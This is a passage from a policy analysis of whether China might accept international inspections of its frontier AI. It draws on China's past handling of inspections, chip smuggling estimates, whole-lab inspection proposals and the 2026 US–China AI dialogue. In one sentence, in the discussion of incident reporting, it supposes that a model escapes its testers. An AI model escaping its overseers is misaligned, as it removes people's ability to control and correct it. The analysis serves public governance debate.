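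China faced few consequences for any of these refusals. No law required Washington to punish it, and sanctions would have had little effect on an arsenal that China builds itself. If China is secretive mainly because its arsenal is weaker, it may become more willing to discuss inspections as that arsenal grows. The Soviet Union similarly accepted limits on its long-range missiles only after it had roughly caught up with the United States. China is also behind in AI chips, which gives it a similar reason to hide its computing power.

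### The second Covid-19 mission in 2021

China accepted one World Health Organization (WHO) mission on the origins of Covid-19 and refused the next a few months later. In January 2021 a group of international experts arrived in Wuhan to work with an equal number of Chinese scientists. Their joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Some of the foreign experts complained that they had not received the raw data on the earliest known patients.

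The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought the report had dismissed the laboratory too quickly. In July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories and research institutions in the Wuhan area. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, rejected the proposal within a week and accused the WHO of disregarding common sense and being arrogant towards science. Chinese officials wanted the search to move to other countries, and some called for an investigation of a US Army laboratory in Maryland.

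China had agreed to the plan for the first mission in advance, and its own scientists helped write the conclusions. It would have had much less control over an audit of Wuhan's laboratories, which might have blamed China for a pandemic that killed millions. The WHO had no power to force an audit, and Beijing had shown the year before, when Australia called for an inquiry, that it could punish countries for asking. In June 2025, a later group of WHO experts reported that China had still not provided the information they had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

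The Chinese government does not regard this as secrecy. In its 2025 white paper, it listed the virus's complete genome sequence among the information it had shared with the world. China did share the sequence, but that does not answer the questions about the laboratories.

### What separates the acceptances from the refusals

*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022) covers both mainstream Chinese thinking about verification and China's practice. China has accepted more inspections than its stated principles would imply. Its practice suggests four conditions that could make acceptance more likely: equal terms, a limited scope, serious consequences for refusing, and little risk to military secrets. The table compares these conditions across seven cases. The entries are judgments, and seven cases are too few to settle which condition matters most.

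| Case | Equal terms? | Limited scope? | High price for refusing? | Little military secrecy at stake? | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border forces, 1996–97 | Yes | Yes, a 100-km zone | Medium: no limits on Russian forces | No | Accepted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Yes | Mostly | Medium: trade restrictions | Mostly | Accepted |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, 2002 | Better than equal for China | Yes | Low | Yes | Accepted |
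| Test-ban inspections, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Medium: international blame | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Audit files, 2022 | On paper | Yes | High | Yes, after some companies left | Accepted |
| Nuclear forces | Not in Beijing's view | No | Low | No | Refused |
| Second Covid-19 mission, 2021 | No | No | Low | Mostly | Refused |

Limited scope best fits the record of when China has accepted inspectors. In every case that it accepted, it knew roughly what they would look at. Equal terms fit almost as well, but Beijing has not always needed real equality. The audit agreement with the United States is reciprocal on paper, yet Washington wrote the law that led to it, and the American side got almost all the practical benefit. China seems to need terms it can present at home as equal.

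What China stood to lose by refusing mattered most where it had already refused for a long time. Those consequences can explain why Beijing changed its mind on audits after more than ten years. The subject and scope of the inspections can't, since they had stayed much the same. The consequences mattered less for the nuclear protocol, because China gave up so little that it needed little persuading.

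Military secrecy explains China's decisions on inspectors less well than one might expect. China opened army units to Russian officers but closed civilian laboratories in Wuhan to the WHO. It has also refused inspections of its nuclear force. Findings from either the laboratories or the nuclear force could have done Beijing serious damage, by embarrassing the party before the whole world or by exposing the nuclear force's hiding places. Inspectors at a chemical plant or an audit firm could embarrass a company, which Beijing can easily survive.

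*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a chapter from the University of Maryland, argues that Beijing has preferred declarations of intent and self-restraint to the numerical limits and detailed checks Washington has favored. It also argues that past progress did not depend on Chinese officials learning to think like Americans. The audit case supports this, since Chinese regulators never conceded that the American view of inspection was right. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes China's current attitude to transparency as selective, which also fits the record.

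### Could bargaining bring AI inspections?

China's record suggests that Beijing could agree to particular inspections because refusing would be worse for it, without giving up its doubts about openness the way Gorbachev did. Xi would only have to decide that the benefits of one narrow arrangement outweighed its drawbacks.

The United States has already used the threat of trade restrictions to seek inspections of technology in China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would restrict trade with companies whose governments prevented American officials from checking how they used controlled US goods. Governments had 60 days to allow a check before the first restrictions applied, with tougher ones to follow. By December, with help from China's commerce ministry, the department had completed enough checks to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified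 buyers. The checks were narrow and Chinese officials accompanied the inspectors, but they covered the kind of goods that AI inspectors would want to trace.

A bargain on AI could borrow several features from the audit agreement. Inspectors could begin in Hong Kong or another place Beijing found easier to accept, and examine records before they saw any machines. A commercial regulator could sign for China, so that the military would not have to. Chinese officials could remove sensitive work beforehand from the sites to be inspected, as they did when state companies delisted from New York. Removing that work would make agreement easier but the inspections less useful, because Washington might be worried precisely about a hidden military training run.

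The pressure on China would be harder to reproduce for AI. The audit law worked because its penalty had a date, followed automatically from the PCAOB's findings and threatened something China could not easily replace. Relief from US chip restrictions is the obvious equivalent, but it has no deadline or automatic trigger, so Beijing can hope to get it by other means. Some Chinese companies also badly wanted the audit dispute settled. Alibaba and Moonshot might push for a deal on chips in the same way, but only if they believed that inspections would bring them more computing power.

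The audit law also required nothing of Americans. Chinese regulators gained a right to inspect US audit firms, but Washington gave up very little by granting it. An agreement on frontier AI would have to give Chinese inspectors access to American laboratories, and a threat aimed only at China could not secure that access. Both governments would need to gain something by accepting inspections and lose something by refusing them, as Russia and China did on their border in 1996.

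Access won by bargaining can also end if the bargain breaks down. The PCAOB judges its access once a year, which is often enough for inspecting accounts. But a large AI training run can take only a few months, so a government that withdrew its consent in January could finish a forbidden model long before the next annual review. An AI agreement of this kind would need either a faster penalty or monitoring equipment that sounded an alarm as soon as access stopped.

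## Would AI inspections cost China more than missile inspections cost Moscow?

China would probably give up more by accepting AI inspections than Moscow did by accepting missile inspections. Soviet inspections mostly exposed missiles that were about to be destroyed, and the Soviet Union was roughly equal to the United States in nuclear arms. AI inspectors would enter working companies in a field where China is behind, and they might find chips that American law forbids China to have. But how much China would lose depends on what inspectors may see, and the United States could lose more than China under the most intrusive arrangement.

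### Why a model is easier to steal than a missile

American inspectors learned the size and number of the Soviet Union's SS-20 missiles, which would not have helped anyone build one. A missile depends on its fuel, its guidance system and a factory with skilled workers, and inspectors could learn little about any of these from the outside of the missile. At Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union was still making a newer missile, the inspectors checked what left the gate and did not tour the assembly lines.

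A trained AI model is a file. The published weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a drive the size of a phone. A rival that copied an unreleased model's weights could run the model on its own chips without knowing how the developer had trained it.

Methods can leak without any copying, because a visiting engineer can remember a useful training technique. They have also become more valuable. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills, took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and was projected to take 55% by late 2026. Laboratories try many training exercises during post-training, and a list of the ones that worked would save a competitor many failed experiments.

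Inspectors might also learn about a data centre's customers. Its job records can show which companies are expanding, or that an army research institute rents machines there.

However, an inspector who only counts chips has no more access to the weights than an electrician working in the same room. Governments have also addressed fears about commercial secrets before. In the late 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that Non-Proliferation Treaty inspectors would take secrets from their civilian nuclear industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed to work mainly at set points in each plant, where it could measure the flow of nuclear material. The United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection so that American companies would face the same burden.

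Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes from the history of nuclear verification that secrecy need not prevent AI verification. Nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But this conclusion depends on preparations that governments have not made, above all secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing the data and software on them.

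### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. For 2026, it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which their developers keep private, and the best open models have been four months behind on average since January. The leading open models have lately been Chinese, so this is a reasonable guide to China's position.

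In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that its results could not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April. According to The Decoder, a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released in December 2025.

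The gap looks much smaller on some tests. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored 3% below their American rivals in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The estimate came from one set of puzzles and tasks, and a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could widen to nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying.

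China is much further behind in compute, the computing power used to train and run models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. In November it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

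Moscow was in a stronger position in 1987 than China is now. The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so Washington could not have learned how to win a war from inspectors counting one class of missile. China has refused to open its smaller nuclear force to inspection partly because it thinks openness favours the stronger side.

That argument applies less directly to AI, because satellites can already find large data centres. China can still hide how many chips they contain and how well its laboratories manage with them. Washington would learn from a chip count how well its export controls were working. If China had fewer chips than expected, American officials might decide they could win the race without an agreement, and if it had more, they could tighten the controls.

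A low chip count could also help Beijing by calming some fears in Washington. Qian describes people there who worry that China has some hidden advantage, even though evaluations consistently show its models behind. But Beijing could not take the information back if Washington used it to press harder.

### The smuggled chips

Many of the chips in Chinese data centres may have arrived in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself.

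By these figures, China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal and domestic sources. If Beijing declared only those, and the middle estimate is right, its first declaration would leave out 660,000, and an inspector could catch the violation on the first visit. If it declared everything, it would admit evasion on a huge scale. Inspectors who recorded serial numbers could also help American prosecutors trace each chip to its first buyer and close the routes that Chinese companies still use.

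Moscow faced something similar on a smaller scale. Its radar station near Krasnoyarsk broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences, as the Soviet government admitted in 1989. But Moscow could dismantle that one station without weakening its missile force, whereas Chinese companies depend on their smuggled chips every day.

Washington could solve much of this problem by promising not to use inspection records to enforce export controls. A neutral body could keep the serial numbers and give Washington only the totals. But Congress would probably object to such an amnesty, and Beijing might doubt that the next administration would respect it.

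Inspectors who read training records might also learn whether Chinese laboratories use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse the laboratories of this, and Chinese developers already face possible American bans because of the accusation.

### Would the United States have more to lose?

Reciprocal inspections would also let Chinese officials into American companies, where they could learn more than American inspectors would in China. American developers generally keep the weights of their best models private, while many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. An American inspector would gain little by stealing weights that anyone can download. Chinese laboratories do have secrets worth protecting, including unreleased models and ways of getting good results from weaker chips. But the most advanced methods are mostly American,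 and a Chinese inspector who learned them could help China catch up sooner.

This matters in Washington because some supporters of a slowdown rely on the American lead to make it safe. Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the lead is six months and inspectors reveal methods worth three months of it, the United States can pause for only half as long. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

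However, better methods would not make up for China's shortage of chips. A Chinese laboratory that learned how an American rival trained its newest model might still lack the chips to do the same, so the United States would probably keep some of its lead.

The risks to both sides depend on what inspectors do. The table compares three arrangements, and its last column is a judgment about which side would give up more.

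| Arrangement | What Americans would learn in China | What Chinese would learn in the United States | Who risks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre counts | Total compute, smuggled chips, and how many chips Huawei can really supply | Exact totals for sites that are already fairly well documented | China |
| Supervised model tests | The abilities of unreleased models, and how well their safeguards work | The abilities of more advanced unreleased models, including hacking skills that companies withhold from the public | Probably the United States |
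| Inspectors resident in laboratories | Training methods, sources of data, any distillation, and work for the army or security services | The most advanced training methods, research plans and weaknesses in computer security | The United States commercially; China politically |

Chip counts, in the first row, could start soonest, but they are awkward for negotiators because they are also the arrangement in which China gives up more than it gets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) can already estimate American holdings from company disclosures, analysts' research and studies of data centres. Chinese inspectors would mostly confirm such estimates, while American inspectors would replace guesses about chip smuggling that range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

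Moscow gave up little by accepting the Stockholm accord as a first step, but Beijing would give up more by accepting chip counts. One solution would be to combine the counts with supervised tests of American models, so that each government got something it wanted. Washington would have to accept that Chinese officials would learn what unreleased American models could do, perhaps before American allies did.

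### Could inspectors work inside the laboratories?

The most ambitious recent proposal, called whole-lab inspection, would station inspectors permanently in AI companies. Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's frontier laboratories. They could question staff and read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They could also use AI systems to search these files for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without human direction. Counting chips could not enforce such a ban,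 because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden research.

They argue mainly that governments do not have to wait for devices that can check a laboratory's work without revealing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart likewise stress that more access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that wants verification soon must therefore accept more intrusion.

Choussat and Khoja answer the trade-secrets objection by arguing that rivals can steal the secrets anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, spies can bribe insiders, and hackers can break into company networks. They think whole-lab inspection would not change much.

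This reply is only partly convincing. Spies get some secrets, at some risk, and companies can respond by tightening their security. An inspector allowed to read everything would get far more at no risk, and the company could not respond that way. American laboratories have also stayed ahead despite years of leaks, which suggests either that the leaks are incomplete or that methods matter less than chips. If the leaks are incomplete, inspections would harm the United States more than Choussat and Khoja expect.

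They also compare their plan to Cold War inspections, in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases. But those inspectors did not read weapons designers' letters or sit in on their meetings. Whole-lab inspection would be closer to placing American officers inside a Soviet missile design bureau, which Gorbachev never accepted.

The worst consequence of AI inspections for Beijing might be political. Messages at a large Chinese laboratory could include instructions from censors, requests from the police and work for the armed forces. Inspectors would see these even if they were looking only for forbidden training runs.

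Hidden laboratories are another difficulty. Choussat and Khoja propose that chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, which would be compared with the chips that inspectors had found. But sales records don't show where a chip went after it was sold. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The comparison would probably show that hundreds of thousands of chips were missing, but not which country had them.

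Choussat and Khoja suggest that if China refused, the United States could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage or cyberattacks, and that China could do the same in return. This would give Chinese security officials reason to worry about the inspectors, since someone who knows how a laboratory's network works can help attack it. The plan would need far more trust than Gorbachev had in Reagan in 1986, or a danger so obvious that both governments feared it more than they feared each other.

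### How inspectors could learn less

Inspections could be designed to reveal fewer of each side's secrets, for example by using a test that gives only a yes-or-no answer to a single question. Nuclear scientists have worked on such tests so that inspectors can confirm a warhead is real without learning how to build one.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the host loads a set of detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern a real warhead would produce. A beam of neutrons then passes through the warhead onto the detectors. If the warhead is real, the two patterns cancel out and every detector gives the same reading, apart from random noise. If it is a fake, the readings differ.

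The host could cheat by loading the detectors with a pattern that suits a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one known to be real. If a cheating host has an even chance of going undetected in one round, its chance of going undetected in ten is less than one in a thousand. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that compared objects in this way without recording data about them.

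Chinese scientists are working on the same problem. In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which does nuclear weapons research, published a design that uses AI. They simulated millions of nuclear components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with lead or less enriched uranium, and trained a neural network to tell them apart, according to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*. A polythene wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detectors would hide the warhead's shape. The two countries would write and train the software together and seal it before the test.

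The researchers criticised the American, British and Russian equipment now used for this job. It reads secret measurements and shows only a yes or no, but its electronics are so complicated that neither side can be sure the other has not hidden a back door in them. The researchers' own design may have a related weakness, since a network trained on real warhead data could retain traces of that data. They still have to convince Chinese military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and foreign governments that it works.

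Foreign specialists can examine the design, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites it. The design shows that people inside China's nuclear weapons establishment have thought seriously about how to admit inspectors without giving away secrets, though it doesn't show that Beijing wants its warheads inspected.

AI inspectors could also ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether any training run exceeded an agreed size. To find the answer, they could use devices that tap the traffic between chips and compare it with what the laboratory had declared. Baker and colleagues would run the analysis on a small group of computers that both sides could guard, so the raw data would never leave. Both governments would vet the devices, much as the Chinese researchers want both sides to build their software. This arrangement could matter a lot to China, because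 checks built into the chips themselves would require it to trust Nvidia's hardware, and Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's.

A device that gives only a yes-or-no answer can also cause disputes. If it reported a violation that China denied, the inspectors would have no evidence to show anyone. They would need permission to look more closely, which the device was supposed to make unnecessary.

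Sealed records could help with this. A laboratory would run each record through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and give inspectors only the codes. Nobody can work out the record from its code, but any change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors could later ask to open a few records and use the codes to check that nobody had altered them.

If a laboratory sealed the records of 10,000 computing jobs and falsified 5% of them, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record, and more than 99% of the records would stay closed. This works only if inspectors can recognise a false record when they read it. Random sampling would also probably miss a forbidden run hidden in a single record, so inspectors would have to open the records of the largest jobs every time.

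Neutral inspectors would reduce the risk of secrets going straight to a rival. An international agency could employ people from third countries and report only whether each side was complying. China already accepts such inspectors at its chemical plants. But neutrality can fail, and Chinese officials would probably cite Iraq as an example. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspectors there to listen to Iraqi military communications. A neutral agency would also have trouble finding staff, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies it would inspect.

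## What do Beijing and Washington now say about checking each other's AI?

Neither Beijing nor Washington is publicly asking to inspect the other's AI. In 2026 they opened a dialogue, agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and talked about comparing how they test models. China's official texts often call for monitoring, but they mostly mean that each government should monitor its own companies. Washington demanded inspections from Moscow in 1986 but now opposes international rules on AI, so Beijing has no such demand to accept or refuse.

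### What China's official texts say about monitoring

China's foreign ministry set out China's basic position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative calls for countries to test AI systems according to their risks and to build them so that people can review, monitor and trace what the systems do. It supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It does not mention inspection or specify who should monitor whom, and it asks foreign AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve.

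The government followed this in July 2025 with an action plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan recommends testing systems for risks and sharing information about threats, and MIRI quotes its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan does not give any country the right to check another's compliance. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference, but he did not describe it as an inspectorate.

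China's national AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the dangers more fully. It lists the misuse of AI in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The second version, from September 2025, pays more attention to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. But the framework is guidance for developers, users and regulators in China, so any monitoring it recommends would take place under Chinese authorities.

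At the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He was probably describing what each state should do at home. The Politburo had used similar words about domestic policy in 2025, and two months after Xi's speech the security minister, Chen Yixin, proposed a domestic platform for the same purposes. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, he said that on-site inspection would confirm their destruction, and Xi has made no such offer about AI.

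According to The Daily Jagran (2026), Xi also told the Shanghai conference that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and he offered to help developing countries build up their AI. He has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These countries might see a strict agreement between China and the United States as an attempt to keep them behind, which gives Beijing a diplomatic reason to avoid proposing one.

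China prefers to deal with AI through the UN. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the UN the "main channel" and said China was willing to continue its talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN institution could in principle employ neutral inspectors, as the chemical weapons organisation does at Chinese plants, but Guo did not suggest this.

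### The talks of 2026, from Beijing to Shenzhen

Chinese and American diplomats had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed. The Asia Society thinks they were fragile because both governments sent general diplomats and security officials who were not backed by an institution with both expertise in frontier models and authority over them.

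Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and said they could hold the talks because the United States was "in the lead". Beijing listed the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first published no matching statement.

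The two governments had still not begun the dialogue when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development on 12 September. Two days later Guo rejected "fearmongering", but he also said all parties should work together on AI, which left room for the talks. Trump did not favour slowing down either, saying on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of national-security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent also wanted "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks,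 so the talks left out the subject on which Beijing most wanted concessions. Chinese state media called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI" and said only that it respected the American wording, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

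Chinese negotiators said they had been short of time and would take up the details in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a 2 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, suggested that the two sides could use that session to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to.

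That last point is the closest these Chinese statements come to enforcement. But a penalty for hiding an incident works only if the other side can find out about it. If a model escaped its testers but stayed on the company's own network, outsiders would probably never learn of it, and the account did not explain how either government could detect such a case in the other's country.

Even notifying each other of AI incidents would require new rules in both countries. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested those that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental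 AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit group, that he also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices" on testing advanced models before companies release them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account and adds that he told the audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. The exchange he hoped for had not yet taken place.

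Exchanging test methods would help each government judge models it could already obtain, and many leading Chinese models are free to download. But Washington would not learn from the exchange what an unreleased Chinese model could do, or whether a Chinese company had run the tests. To learn that, an American official would need to watch the test or have some other proof of the result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human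 control of military SI*, so an inspector would have no text to check either country's behaviour against.

### Has the dialogue met, and what is planned for Miami?

The two governments have held at least one session of their AI dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, counts the September talks between Bessent and He as the first session and reports that the two sides set the second for 27 November. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have replaced the second session, because on 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said the next session was due that month. It is unclear whether the officials met on the 27th.

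Trump and Xi should meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but not AI, as the business they still have to settle. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for the two leaders to meet. They could still add AI to their talks, but inspections are unlikely to come up unless their officials have prepared the subject.

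Relations over technology have worsened since Shenzhen. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that on 4 December Guo accused Washington of abusing export controls and trying to build a "technological iron curtain". It also says that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking. Both governments are therefore trying to keep some of their AI technology from each other while they talk about safety.

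### What Washington wants

Trump told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and would not allow it.

Trump's other remarks are hard to reconcile with this. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reports that on 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. But on 20 November, a day after his APEC speech, he told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

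The APEC speech and the promise of guardrails may be consistent if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. Washington and Beijing would still disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the UN to play the main role, partly because many developing countries would support China there, while Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly. If the two countries ever agreed to inspections, the choice of forum would probably decide whether the inspectors came from the rival country or from neutral ones.

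Bessent presents the American lead in AI as the reason Washington can safely hold talks. He has also said that American laboratories must keep that lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that relies on its lead for protection has little reason to limit its own laboratories, and without limits inspectors would have little to check. It also has reason to keep Chinese officials out of those laboratories.

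Washington does not have firm rights to inspect American AI laboratories either. A June 2026 executive order encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests. CAISI, which tests models for the government, also relies on voluntary arrangements with companies, and officials reportedly told it in June to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Before Washington could admit Chinese inspectors, it would need the power to make American companies let them in, as Congress gave it over chemical plants.

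Some American politicians want far more AI regulation than their government currently does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. If her view prevailed, Washington would want to know whether China had paused too, which would greatly strengthen the case for inspections.

### How the missing demand changes the Soviet comparison

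Gorbachev agreed to inspections at Stockholm after the West had been asking Moscow for them for more than two years. The 2026 talks differ from the Stockholm conference in other ways too.

| | Stockholm, 1984–86 | US–China AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for inspections | NATO, with Washington the most insistent | Neither government |
| What inspectors would check | Whether governments had announced their large military exercises | Nothing yet, since the talks have set no limits on AI |
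| Who negotiated | Full-time delegations led by ambassadors | Mainly trade officials under Bessent and He |
| What agreeing would bring | An arms accord before Reykjavik and a later disarmament conference | Washington has offered nothing in return |

If Xi agreed now to accept American inspectors, he could not be sure of getting anything in return. Washington might gladly count China's chips and still refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American companies. Gorbachev ran less risk because he knew roughly which agreement his concession would make possible.

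Without a demand for inspections, it is also hard to tell what China would refuse. Gromyko mocked inspection in 1984 in reply to a Western proposal, so the Soviet position was clear. No Chinese leader is known to have publicly rejected inspections of frontier AI. Outsiders have to guess China's position from its nuclear secrecy, its security laws and the objections of scholars such as Cai Cuihong. These give good reason to expect a refusal at first, but China also resisted audit inspections for years and then accepted them when the consequences of refusing became more serious.

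Chinese officials who might favour inspections are also in a weaker position than Oleg Grinevsky was in June 1986, when he could tell the Politburo that Moscow had to answer a Western demand if it wanted an agreement. A Chinese official who took the risk of raising the idea today could not promise that the Americans would be interested.

However, because Xi has not publicly ruled out AI inspections, he could accept them without openly contradicting himself. He could also propose them first. The Soviet General Staff drafted its 1985 disarmament plan expecting the Americans to refuse, and Chinese officials could offer mutual inspections with the same expectation. Washington would then face the problem it had in 1987, when Gorbachev offered more inspection than it wanted. Such an offer would be propaganda at first, but it could become policy, as the Soviet generals' plan did under Gorbachev.

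### Is Beijing signalling an opening?

Analysts disagree about how much more the talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both. He still thinks talking could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

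Other observers see the agreement as a more important start. Several analysts thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the summit's trade deals, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, went further and said that a policy window had opened and both sides were willing, but Beijing had an interest in presenting the summit as a success.

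MIRI makes the most hopeful case based on Chinese statements. It advocates an agreement and chose statements that show China wanting to coordinate, but several come from senior officials. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, whom some see as a possible successor to Xi, said at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

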